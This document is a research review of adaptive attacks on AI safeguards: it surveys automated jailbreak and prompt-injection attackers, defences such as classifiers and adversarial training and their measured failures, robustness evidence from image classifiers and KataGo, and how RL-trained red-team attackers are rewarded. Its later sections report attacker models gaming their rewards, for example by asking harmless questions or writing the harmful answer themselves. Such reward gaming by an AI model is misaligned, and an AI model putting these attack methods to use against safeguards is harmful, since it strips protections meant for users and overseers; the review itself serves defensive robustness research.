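An attacker whose old prompt stops working can revise it. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 47 published jailbreak methods to an AI agent that rewrote each one in response to the defending models' replies. The revisions improved 44 of the methods and raised the average attack success rate across four models from 18.8% to 47.3%. One method rose from 0.5% to 60.5% while keeping its central idea. Some of this gain could have come from tailoring the methods to those four models, so the researchers also tested a selection of the best methods on three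 models not used in the revision. On these three models, the revised and newly invented methods had an average success rate of 64.6%, compared with 37.5% for the best originals.

### How the judge and the number of tries change the result

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the replies in several ways. The simplest method counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. By this measure, translation was the most successful attack, at 96.0%. When a language model judged whether the replies actually helped, translation's success rate was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. Of the 50 translation replies from one of the models, 31 only translated the harmful request back into English.

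The second judge followed the scoring rules of StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024. The judge first decides whether a reply is a refusal, setting $r=1$ if so and $r=0$ if not. It then rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) the reply is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

$$z=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

A refusal scores 0, and an answer with top marks for both specificity and convincingness scores 1. An answer with 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores $3/8$.

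Nguyen and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a success. Averaging the scores instead can change which defender looks safer. Suppose one defender answers every harmful request with a vague reply that scores 0.375, while another refuses 70% of the requests and answers the other 30% in full. The second looks safer by average score, at 0.30 against 0.375, but the first looks safer by success rate, at 0% against 30%. Someone who wants a working poison recipe would do better with the second defender, because it sometimes answers in full.

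The number of tries can matter as much as the judge. If an attack has a 2% chance of success on each of 100 independent tries, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87.$$

If each try has the same 2% chance of working on every request, the chance of at least one success on a given request is 18% after ten tries and passes 50% at the 35th. If the attack instead always works on 2% of requests and never works on the rest, the success rate is still 2% after 100 tries per request. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than this calculation predicts.

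The contest rate of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 is a rate per attempt, so it cannot be compared with the share of goals an attacker eventually reaches. Giving two attacks different numbers of tries can even reverse their ranking. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, an attack that repeatedly reworded the request led one based on nested fictional scenes by 32 percentage points, but the rewording attack was allowed up to 25 replies per request and the fictional one only a single reply. When each was allowed five, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points.

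More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. A judge that mistakes one harmless reply in a hundred for a harmful one has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 harmless replies. If one reply judged harmful is enough to count as a successful attack, a perfectly safe model could appear to fail on most requests.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested how much published robustness figures depended on weak attackers. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, took twelve defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and chose the attacks they thought most likely to break each one.

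"The Attacker Moves Second" tested defences with four kinds of attack. The first followed gradients, as GCG does. The second used a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for succeeding against the defence. The third was a search program in which a language model rewrote promising prompts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth was a contest with over 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

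Eight of the defences aim to stop prompt injection in agents. The following results are from AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent except in the last row.

| Defence | Method | Success of fixed attack | Success of search | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions | 28% | 99% | 75% |
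| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 26% | 94% | 77%* |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Classifier | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and flags repeated actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trained version of Llama 3.3 | 5% | 96% | 73% |

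\* With GPT-5 Mini as the agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure was 72%.

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it cut the number of user tasks the agent completed by about half. Model strength gave little protection either. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios.

Three of the other four defences also failed almost completely. RPO adds a protective prompt tuned against known jailbreaks, but 98% of the reinforcement-learning attacker's attacks on it succeeded. Attacks on Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful material, succeeded 100% of the time. StruQ trains a model to keep instructions separate from data, and the attacker succeeded in every case tested. The fourth defence, Data Sentinel, is a detector that checks whether a piece of text stops a model from repeating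 a secret key. The attacker evaded it every time and redirected the model to a different task with over 80% accuracy.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign all trained the main model on attacks, and at least three of the four classifiers also learned from known attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks does not generalise to attackers who adapt. They point out that in image recognition, only training with attacks optimised inside the training loop produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training.

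These failures are therefore evidence mainly against the slower form of adversarial training, in which developers prepare the attacks in advance. Data Sentinel is closer to the methods with a live attacker, because its developers trained it with a minimax objective, but the minimax game was narrow. The successful attacks redefined the user's task without disturbing the secret-key check, so Data Sentinel's failure is weak evidence about how a chat model trained against a broader attacker would perform.

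Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers more information than many outsiders would have. The search program saw the classifiers' confidence scores, and the reinforcement-learning attacker received each defence's description from its paper. They justify this as standard practice in security, where a defence should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it needed a median of only 14 queries if the model was defended by Spotlighting and 46 if it was defended by PIGuard.

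People did even better than the search. In 29 scenarios that both faced, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares many people with a single run of a program, but the best individual who tried all 29 also did better than the program, succeeding in 75%. The contest was less useful for comparing defences. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 23.8% of the time with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. A filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who attacked each version and how hard they tried.

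In a later revision of their paper, Chen and colleagues cite the search and acknowledge that their defence, Meta-SecAlign, is still "vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks". Their training did make some adaptive attacks harder. On a different benchmark, GCG succeeded 47% of the time against the defended model and 98% of the time against the original.

### Stronger attackers in late 2026

Adaptive jailbreaks still work on newer models. In their second stage, Ma and colleagues let a coding agent choose among the original and revised methods and adapt them to each of 50 harmful requests. With at most ten queries per request, the agent succeeded on 100% of the requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. An attempt counted as a success only if the judge gave the reply the highest of five harmfulness grades.

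The evidence on prompt injection is more mixed. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that less than 1% of the attacks collected in Gray Swan's public contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. That figure comes from replayed attacks, so they built a new attacker to test whether the problem was close to solved. It consists of sixteen AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and their best attempts and can try up to 320 prompts per scenario.

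Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models tested, resisted in 87% of the 100 scenarios after 150 tries and in 66% after the full 320. None of the other six resisted in more than 10% after 320 tries. The models ran without the extra defences that Google normally places around Gemini. The attacker's goals were mostly harmless, such as logging a blood pressure reading during a request to book a tutor. A model might be more likely to resist an instruction to steal a password. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to test whether a model ignores planted instructions in general, not only those it recognises as dangerous.

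Measured robustness depended heavily on which model ran the attack. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario at 150 tries when three older Gemini models were the attackers, but in 87% of scenarios when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself. An adaptive test run a few months earlier, with the best attackers the researchers had then, could have given it a perfect score.

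## Evidence from image classifiers and Go programs

Researchers tested whether robustness carries over to new attacks on image classifiers and Go-playing programs before they tested it in chat models. Failures are easy to score there because a picture has a correct label and a game of Go has a winner. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen attacker as one who can make every change the defender trained on, and some others.

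### Training on one kind of image change

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 image classifiers against eight kinds of attack and tested each classifier on the kinds it had not been trained against. The most common attack, $L_\infty$, can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount. The $L_2$ attack limits the sum of the squared changes, and the $L_1$ attack limits the sum of their sizes, so both can change a few pixels a lot. A fourth attack warps the picture, and a fifth alters its compressed JPEG form. The other three add fog, snow or a wavy texture called Gabor noise, and search for the most damaging version, for example by adjusting the brightness and direction of the snowflakes.

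Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues scored each classifier against what direct training can achieve:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the classifier's accuracy under attack $A$ at strength $\varepsilon_k$, and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy a standard network reached after training on $A$. A score of 100 means the classifier resists the attack as well as networks trained on it. For $L_\infty$, the networks trained on the attack got 84.6% of pictures right at the weakest strength and 12.9% at the strongest, and their six accuracies add up to 362.8. A classifier whose six accuracies added up to half that, 181.4, would score 50.

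The overall score averages the six attacks other than $L_\infty$ and $L_2$, which developers may use in training. An ordinary classifier scored 14.0. Training on $L_2$ raised this to 50.7, with gains against warping, snow and Gabor noise, but not fog. Robustness therefore carried over even to attacks that look nothing like small pixel changes, but it was only about half of what training directly on the unseen attacks would have given. Training on $L_2$ also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 86.7% to 76.8%.

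Training against a stronger attack could make a classifier less robust to unseen attacks. When the $L_\infty$ attacker could move each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, the trained classifier scored 72.1 against $L_\infty$ and 42.3 on the unseen attacks. With a limit of 16, the $L_\infty$ score rose to 89.1, but the score on unseen attacks fell to 37.5. A developer who tested only with $L_\infty$ would have missed this decline. Training on $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ together took twice the computation of $L_2$ training and scored 50.9, almost the same as $L_2$ alone.

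Training without an attacker also gave some protection. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image alterations, raised a standard network's overall score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its ordinary accuracy.

### Conflicts between attacks

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that resisting one attack can make it impossible to resist another. Their proof uses artificial data in which each example has one strong feature and many weak ones. For example, the strong feature could usually be $+1$ for positive examples and $-1$ for negative ones, while each of 100 weak features averages $+0.2$ for positive examples and $-0.2$ for negative ones.

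An $L_\infty$ attacker who can change each feature by 0.4 can reverse all the weak averages but cannot reverse the strong feature. An $L_1$ attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but reversing the weak ones would cost 40. Now compare two attacked examples:

- A positive example after the $L_1$ attack has a strong feature of $-1$ and weak features averaging $+0.2$.
- A negative example after the $L_\infty$ attack also has a strong feature of $-1$ and weak features averaging $+0.2$.

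The classifier cannot tell them apart, so any label it gives is wrong for one of them. The same is true with the signs swapped. Every classifier is therefore wrong at least half the time when averaged over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same label. Tramèr and Boneh proved a slightly weaker conflict between $L_\infty$ changes and small rotations and shifts. They caution that real data are much more complicated, so the theorem does not show that such conflicts are unavoidable in practice.

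Tramèr and Boneh found a milder conflict on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Separate networks trained on $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ attacks classified 71.0% and 66.2% of pictures correctly against the kind of attack each was trained on. A single network could therefore be expected to reach at most 66.2% against an attacker free to choose either. They trained one network on whichever attack caused the larger loss for each picture, and it reached 61.1%, about five points below that limit. The network trained on $L_\infty$ alone reached only 16.4% against the same attacker.

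But an attacker can also mix two attacks that the defender knows. Tramèr and Boneh used part of the attacker's budget for a rotation and the rest for pixel changes. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both attacks classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker had to choose one of them, and 56.0% when it could mix them. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

In the digit experiments, a network trained against $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks seemed to resist all three, but training had flattened its loss around many pictures, so gradient-based attacks had no gradient to follow. Attacks that did not need gradients reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

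### Training on changes that people cannot see

Instead of adding attacks one at a time, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover every change too small for a person to notice. No formula for human perception exists, so they compared how a neural network processes the two pictures:

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert_2.$$

The function $\phi$ collects the network's internal activations, scaled to balance the layers. The perceptual distance between two pictures is the distance between their values of $\phi$. The researchers showed people pairs of pictures and asked whether the two were the same. The perceptual distance predicted the answers well, with a correlation of 0.94 for the best network. The researchers then trained classifiers with the usual minimax objective, but let the attacker make any change within a set perceptual distance.

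They tested the result on photographs from 100 categories, with five kinds of attack that were not used in training. The table gives the share of photographs each classifier labelled correctly.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Worst of the five attacks | Strongest perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $L_\infty$ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| $L_2$ | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
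| Perceptual | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the best perceptual classifier scored 27.8%, against 21.4% for one trained on all the test attacks, though it was less accurate on unaltered pictures. Training on a well-chosen set of changes can therefore protect against several attacks that the developer never named. However, the last column shows that the strongest perceptual attack, a more thorough version of the one used in training, still defeated the classifier almost every time. The method also leaves out visible changes, such as a sticker on an object, which may fool a classifier without fooling people.

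### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can also fail on new pictures when the attack stays the same. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, measured networks' errors under attack throughout training. The error on training pictures kept falling, but the error on test pictures fell for a while and then rose, a pattern they called robust overfitting. For CIFAR-10 under $L_\infty$ attack, the test error reached a low of 43.2% and ended at 51.4%. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, it rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5%. This rarely happens with deep networks trained in the ordinary way, and developers usually train them for as long as they can.

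The best simple remedy was to stop training early, when robustness on a separate set of pictures was highest. With early stopping, the basic method matched TRADES, a newer method that had reported an error of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues found that nearly all recent algorithms improved on the basic method by no more than early stopping did.

Conflicting attacks may make overfitting worse. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks, trained on two attacks, reached 100% accuracy on attacked training pictures. They suggest that the networks may have memorised these pictures because they lacked features that withstood both attacks. However, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that some large networks can fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data, if the classes are far enough apart. They also concluded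 that some gap between training and test robustness is inevitable.

Early stopping uses images kept out of training to decide when training has gone on too long. Kang and colleagues' scores for $L_\infty$ kept rising after protection against other attacks had begun to fall, so a developer who wants to do the same for new attacks would need to keep some attacks out of training and test the model against them throughout.

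In 2025 the basic defence was still to find the slightly altered picture that the model handles worst and train on it, as *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes. Nasr and colleagues noted that this still gave meaningful protection only against the kinds of attack used in training.

### How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

These failures may occur because the classifiers aren't good enough. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this possibility on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned by playing against itself. KataGo searches ahead before each move, and the amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it explores. It plays better than any human at 64 visits.

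Some of the same researchers had earlier trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, and in 72% at ten million. The attacker trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could also query KataGo's network to predict the reply to each move it considered. The attacker loses to amateurs, and it beats KataGo only by getting it to form a large ring of stones around a small group, then capturing the whole ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. A human can easily escape by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

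KataGo's developer began adding hand-made ring positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023, the new network, playing without search, won 94.1% of games against the old attacker, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against this defence and two others.

The second defence was nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until it could beat that attacker. The attacker then trained against the improved defender. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

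| Defender | New attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
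| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack was a new technique. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The other attackers in the table all used versions of the ring that differed in its shape or in the stones inside it. People find these versions equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to stop each one it trained on without learning the general idea, so a network may have to learn separate defenses against attacks that people see as a single technique.

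Training against a known attack was quick and effective. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attacker and the December ring attacker to the program's training. By the May 2024 network, the gift attacker's success rate had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the ring attacker's from 65% to 3%. An attacker using the larger ring then beat the same network after further training equivalent to 293 days on one graphics processor.

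### Whether more rounds would have worked

One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about the original attack, thought that KataGo might have a couple of bugs that more training could remove, or might have a new exploit however many problems its developer fixed. Tseng and colleagues' results fit the second possibility better, but they come from only nine rounds. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, so faster attack methods would have allowed many more rounds.

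The defences also made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits. A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of the work, suggested that this attack and the gift attack set up a disaster just beyond what the network can predict, which would explain why extra search helps. But extra search helped much less against the best ring attackers.

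Tseng and colleagues report that the separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the computation that went into the defender. This figure overstates the attacker's advantage, because most of the defender's total went into learning Go. The nine rounds of adversarial training added about 6,600 processor-days, and the attacker used about 1,400, or 21% of that. The hardened defender also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the network it started from.

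The transformer's failure counts against the theory that convolutional networks cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. In self-play, a program always faces an equally strong opponent that plays the same way, so it may never encounter the strange positions that a weak but specialised attacker creates. Co-training with a separate attacker should help, but in the nine-round experiment the attackers kept returning to rings and provided too little variety.

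Go should have been an easy place to achieve robustness. The rules are fixed, an attacker has a limited number of legal moves, and the final score determines the winner without error. The failures therefore cannot come from a mistaken judge or a vague goal, as they might with a chat model. Perfect play would also be perfectly robust, so the game creates no conflict between skill and safety. The defender could beat any human in normal play, but it was far from an equilibrium, where no attacker could have exploited it.

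The most recent KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and they did not test the larger networks that KataGo's developer began releasing that month. The program remains very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but the Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that he started with a two-stone advantage and that KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and protecting his lead.

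### Objections to applying these results to language models

Language models may generalise better because they begin with much broader knowledge. KataGo was trained on little besides its own games, whereas a language model's training data includes descriptions of scams in news reports, novels and court records. The model may already have a general concept of a scam that safety training can connect to refusal. Images offer only weak evidence against this. In tests by Kang and colleagues, a network trained on about a billion pictures scored 19.0 on unseen attacks, compared with 13.4 for the same design without the extra data. But neither network had adversarial training, so the comparison does not show the effect of combining it with broad knowledge. Experiments on language models of different sizes provide better evidence.

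A language model can also refuse, while a classifier has to choose a label and a Go program has to move. When a request looks strange, refusing may do little harm, and the developer can pass the conversation to a second model or a person. This is an advantage, but a developer can't use it too often, or the model will refuse too many legitimate requests.

The Go attackers also had unusual freedom. They could play a frozen defender for as long as they liked, whereas a company can block suspicious accounts and update its model. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that change while the attacker is still learning. These would not protect a model whose weights are public, since an attacker can practise on a private copy. An attack that takes a lot of computation to discover may also need little to reuse. A human expert learned to carry out several of the Go attacks by hand, and a jailbreak can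 be even easier to copy.

Other differences make language models harder to defend. Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this difficult in Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended settings, where attackers have more options and success is harder to judge. Their expectation is reasonable, but it rests on an analogy, and language models' broad knowledge and ability to refuse could outweigh the extra difficulty.

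Tramèr and Boneh's theorem relies on two attacks that make examples from opposite classes identical, so it applies to jailbreaks only in a narrow case. Most jailbreaks still contain some sign of what the user wants. But a poisoner and a worried parent could use exactly the same words to ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. If the model sees only the question, training cannot teach it to answer the parent and refuse the poisoner.

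## How the attacker is built and rewarded

What a defender learns depends on the attacks used to train it. Developers can get those attacks from people, a prompted language model, a search over tokens (the words and parts of words a language model reads and writes), or a model trained to produce them.

| Source | Cost | Access to the defender | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Paid time for every attack | Replies | Ordinary language |
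| Prompted model | Computing time for every attack, but no training | Replies | Ordinary language |
| Search over tokens | Many runs of the defender for every attack | Usually its weights or probabilities | Often gibberish |
| Trained model | Expensive training, then cheap attacks | Replies during training, sometimes nothing afterwards | Ordinary language, if training favours it |

People and models tend to find different failures. Perez and colleagues found that 36% of the questions written by paid human adversaries were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% for attacker models trained by reinforcement learning and 2.3% for a prompted model.

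Prompted models have since become much better attackers. Wallace and colleagues reran scenarios from the prompt-injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues described, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. When prompted to write a single attack, GPT-5.5 succeeded about as often as the human contestants. It did better when it could first test its attacks on the defender, and GPT-Red, which OpenAI had trained to attack this way, did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

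Token search produces text that a filter can often recognise. The usual measure of readability is perplexity, which *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) defines for a text of $n$ tokens as

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln \Pr(w_i\mid w_{<i})\Big).$$

If a language model assigns each token a probability of 1/20 based on the tokens before it, the perplexity is 20. Gibberish has a far higher perplexity because the model assigns each token a much lower probability.

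Optimised strings also tend to work best on the model they were made for. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ADV-LLM, a model that learned to write such strings by attacking a version of Llama 3. It succeeded on 69.2% of HarmBench requests against the closely related Llama 3.1, but on only 29.6% against GPT-4.1-mini. Their own attacker, also called SEMA, trained against a Llama model too, but it writes readable conversations. It succeeded on 70.6% of requests against Llama 3.1 and 79.8% against GPT-4.1-mini. SEMA could also use several turns per attack, so readability is not the only difference between the two attackers.

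*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares the compute used by such different methods by counting the arithmetic operations in every part of an attack, including the defender's replies, the judge's verdicts and any gradients. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) estimates two operations per token for each of a model's parameters, plus four more if a gradient is computed. Running 500 tokens through an 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 8 trillion operations, or 24 trillion with a gradient.

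Ready-made jailbreaks seem to take no effort by this measure because someone else has already done the search. A trained attacker can also seem to take little effort because much of its search was done during training. The computation used for that training varies enormously. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran all their experiments for *CHASE* on one graphics card, while OpenAI used roughly as much computation for GPT-Red as for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model.

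### One round of training

CHASE follows the usual loop of attack, judgement and update, but the attacker writes eight versions of each seed, such as a request for a scam email. The attacker is Hermes 4, a 14-billion-parameter model. The defender, Llama 3.1, answers all eight versions, and the update depends on how their scores compare. The attacker's instructions are to preserve the seed's intent, but they describe no jailbreak techniques, so it has to discover them by trial and error.

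The attacker also has to produce attacks when asked, rather than refuse. Feng and colleagues found that one small Llama model refused every time and so learned nothing. To fix this, they first fine-tuned it on attack plans that it had written itself when given the opening characters of its answer. Liu, Kemik and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia instead started from a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that someone had already modified to remove its refusals (*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, 2026). They attack the safeguards on financial chatbots.

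The update has to take account of how hard each seed is. A score of 0.3 may be excellent for a request that the defender nearly always refuses and poor for an easier one. Many reinforcement learning methods train a second network, typically as large as the first, to predict what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without this network by comparing several outputs for the same prompt. In the form given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the advantage of output $i$ in a group of $G$ is

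$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)},$$

where $R_i$ is its reward. Suppose four rewrites of the scam request earn 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.4. The squared differences from the mean are 0.25, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3. The advantages are

$$\frac{0.5}{0.3}\approx 1.67,\qquad \frac{-0.1}{0.3}\approx -0.33,\qquad -0.33,\qquad \frac{-0.3}{0.3}=-1.$$

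The update makes the tokens in the first rewrite more probable and those in the other three less probable, with the largest decrease for the last. The two rewrites that earned 0.3 count as failures here, but either would have been the best in a group where the others earned nothing.

*OR Else* (2026) points out that these estimates depend on the size of the group, the spread of its rewards and the formula for the standard deviation. Some software divides the sum of the squared differences above by three instead of four, which lowers the first advantage from 1.67 to 1.44.

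Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify noise. If all four rewards were ten times smaller, the advantages would be the same, so trivial differences between four failures would change the attacker as much as a real success. The bank's researchers add 0.1 to the standard deviation to prevent this. The first advantage then becomes 1.25 for the original rewards and 0.38 for the smaller ones. When all the rewards are equal, there is no information about which rewrite to prefer, so an attacker that fails every time learns nothing, as happened against most of the defences in *RAISED*.

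GRPO normally limits how far the attacker moves in two ways. In AdvGRPO, the Microsoft system described in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the attacker gains nothing more from raising the probability of a token in a successful attack once that probability is 20% higher than when the attacker wrote the batch. A second term penalises drift from the original model, much like the penalty that Paulus and colleagues use to keep attacks readable. The penalty for each token is proportional to $q-\ln q-1$, where $q$ is the original model's probability for the token divided by the attacker's. This expression is zero if the two probabilities are equal, 0.19 if the attacker's is twice the original model's and 1.40 if it is ten times as high.

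### How attackers cheat

An attacker can avoid refusals by asking for something harmless. Feng and colleagues rewarded one attacker whenever the defender's reply contained no refusal phrase. It learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms. The defenders never refused, but a language-model judge found that none of the replies fulfilled the original harmful requests. When the researchers removed the check for the original intent from their normal reward, the attacker's real success rate fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, while refusals became rarer.

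An attacker can also do the harmful work itself. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that in longer conversations attackers often answered the harmful request instead of writing a prompt to get the answer from the defender. AdvGRPO gives a prompt zero reward if its layout suggests an answer, for example with code blocks or numbered lists. Wallace and colleagues reject jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the reply gives the user nothing new. They also reject conversations unlike anything a real user would plausibly write.

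At the bank, one target was a detector for personal information in text. The attacker had to include a particular value, such as a phone number, in a form that the detector would miss. If the attacker left the value out or changed a digit, the detector reported nothing and the attack looked successful. The attacker therefore gets no reward unless the correct value is present.

Checking for the value is difficult because a disguise that fools the detector can fool the checker too. An earlier language-model checker wrongly accepted 13.5% of the attacks in which the value was missing and wrongly rejected 11.0% of those in which it was present. The best replacement, a commercial model called Jev, reduced these errors to 2.5% and 3.0%. Wrong acceptances reward cheating, and wrong rejections discourage disguises that work.

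The judge can also credit an attack for causing the wrong failure. The bank's researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to decide whether a chatbot's reply broke a particular policy. They picked out 274 attacks that the judge had counted as successes even though its explanation suggested a different fault, and one researcher confirmed that all of them had missed their goal. Jev rejected 223 of the 274. These cases do not show how common the error is, and the attacker may have found them by chance. But reinforcement learning makes an attacker more likely to repeat whatever earned it credit, even if it first did so by accident.

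Judging each goal by its own criteria may make it harder for the attacker to cheat. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found little cheating with varied, detailed scoring rubrics. Early runs that rewarded the attacker for triggering a single automatic detector produced simpler attacks and more cheating.

### Multiplying scores instead of adding them

CHASE gives the attacker a reward for getting past the defender's refusals and for keeping the original intent:

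$$R=S_{\text{bypass}}\times I_{\text{intent}},\qquad S_{\text{bypass}}=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}.$$

The symbols $r$, $s$ and $c$ are StrongREJECT's scores for refusal, specificity and convincingness, except that $s$ and $c$ here run from 0 to 1. A separate judge sets $I_{\text{intent}}$, also from 0 to 1, by comparing the defender's reply with the seed. Because this judge scores the reply, the attacker can disguise the request to any degree, provided the reply still serves the original purpose.

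Suppose one rewrite turns a request for malware into a general programming question. The defender answers in detail, so the rewrite scores 0.9 for bypass but only 0.1 for intent. A second rewrite keeps the request and gets a partial answer, scoring 0.5 for bypass and 0.4 for intent. If the reward were the average of the two scores, the harmless question would get the higher reward, 0.50 compared with 0.45. With the product, it gets the lower one, 0.09 compared with 0.20. In a group of only these two rewrites, GRPO would give the harmless question an advantage of $+1$ under the average and $-1$ under the product.

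Suppose a third rewrite draws a reply that touches on most of the malware request but is vague and unconvincing, scoring 0.8 for intent and 0.2 for bypass. Averaging the two scores again ranks this reply above the partial answer, 0.50 to 0.45, but multiplying them ranks it below, 0.16 to 0.20. A high score on one measure can make up for a low score on the other in an average, but the lower score limits the total in a product.

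Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, gave an attacker specific harmful goals and rewarded it with the average of two scores, one for whether the reply met the goal and one for whether OpenAI's moderation filter classified the reply as unsafe. The attacker learned mostly to raise the second score and neglected the first. It succeeded 89% of the time as measured by the filter, but met its specific goal only 15% of the time.

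A reward that multiplies scores still depends on those scores being accurate. On 100 examples, the scores from CHASE's intent judge correlated well with those of three human raters, all members of the research team. But the judge's scores differed from the raters' average by 0.169 on a 0-to-1 scale. If the judge overrated the harmless programming question by that much, the question's reward would rise from 0.09 to 0.24 and exceed the partial answer's 0.20.

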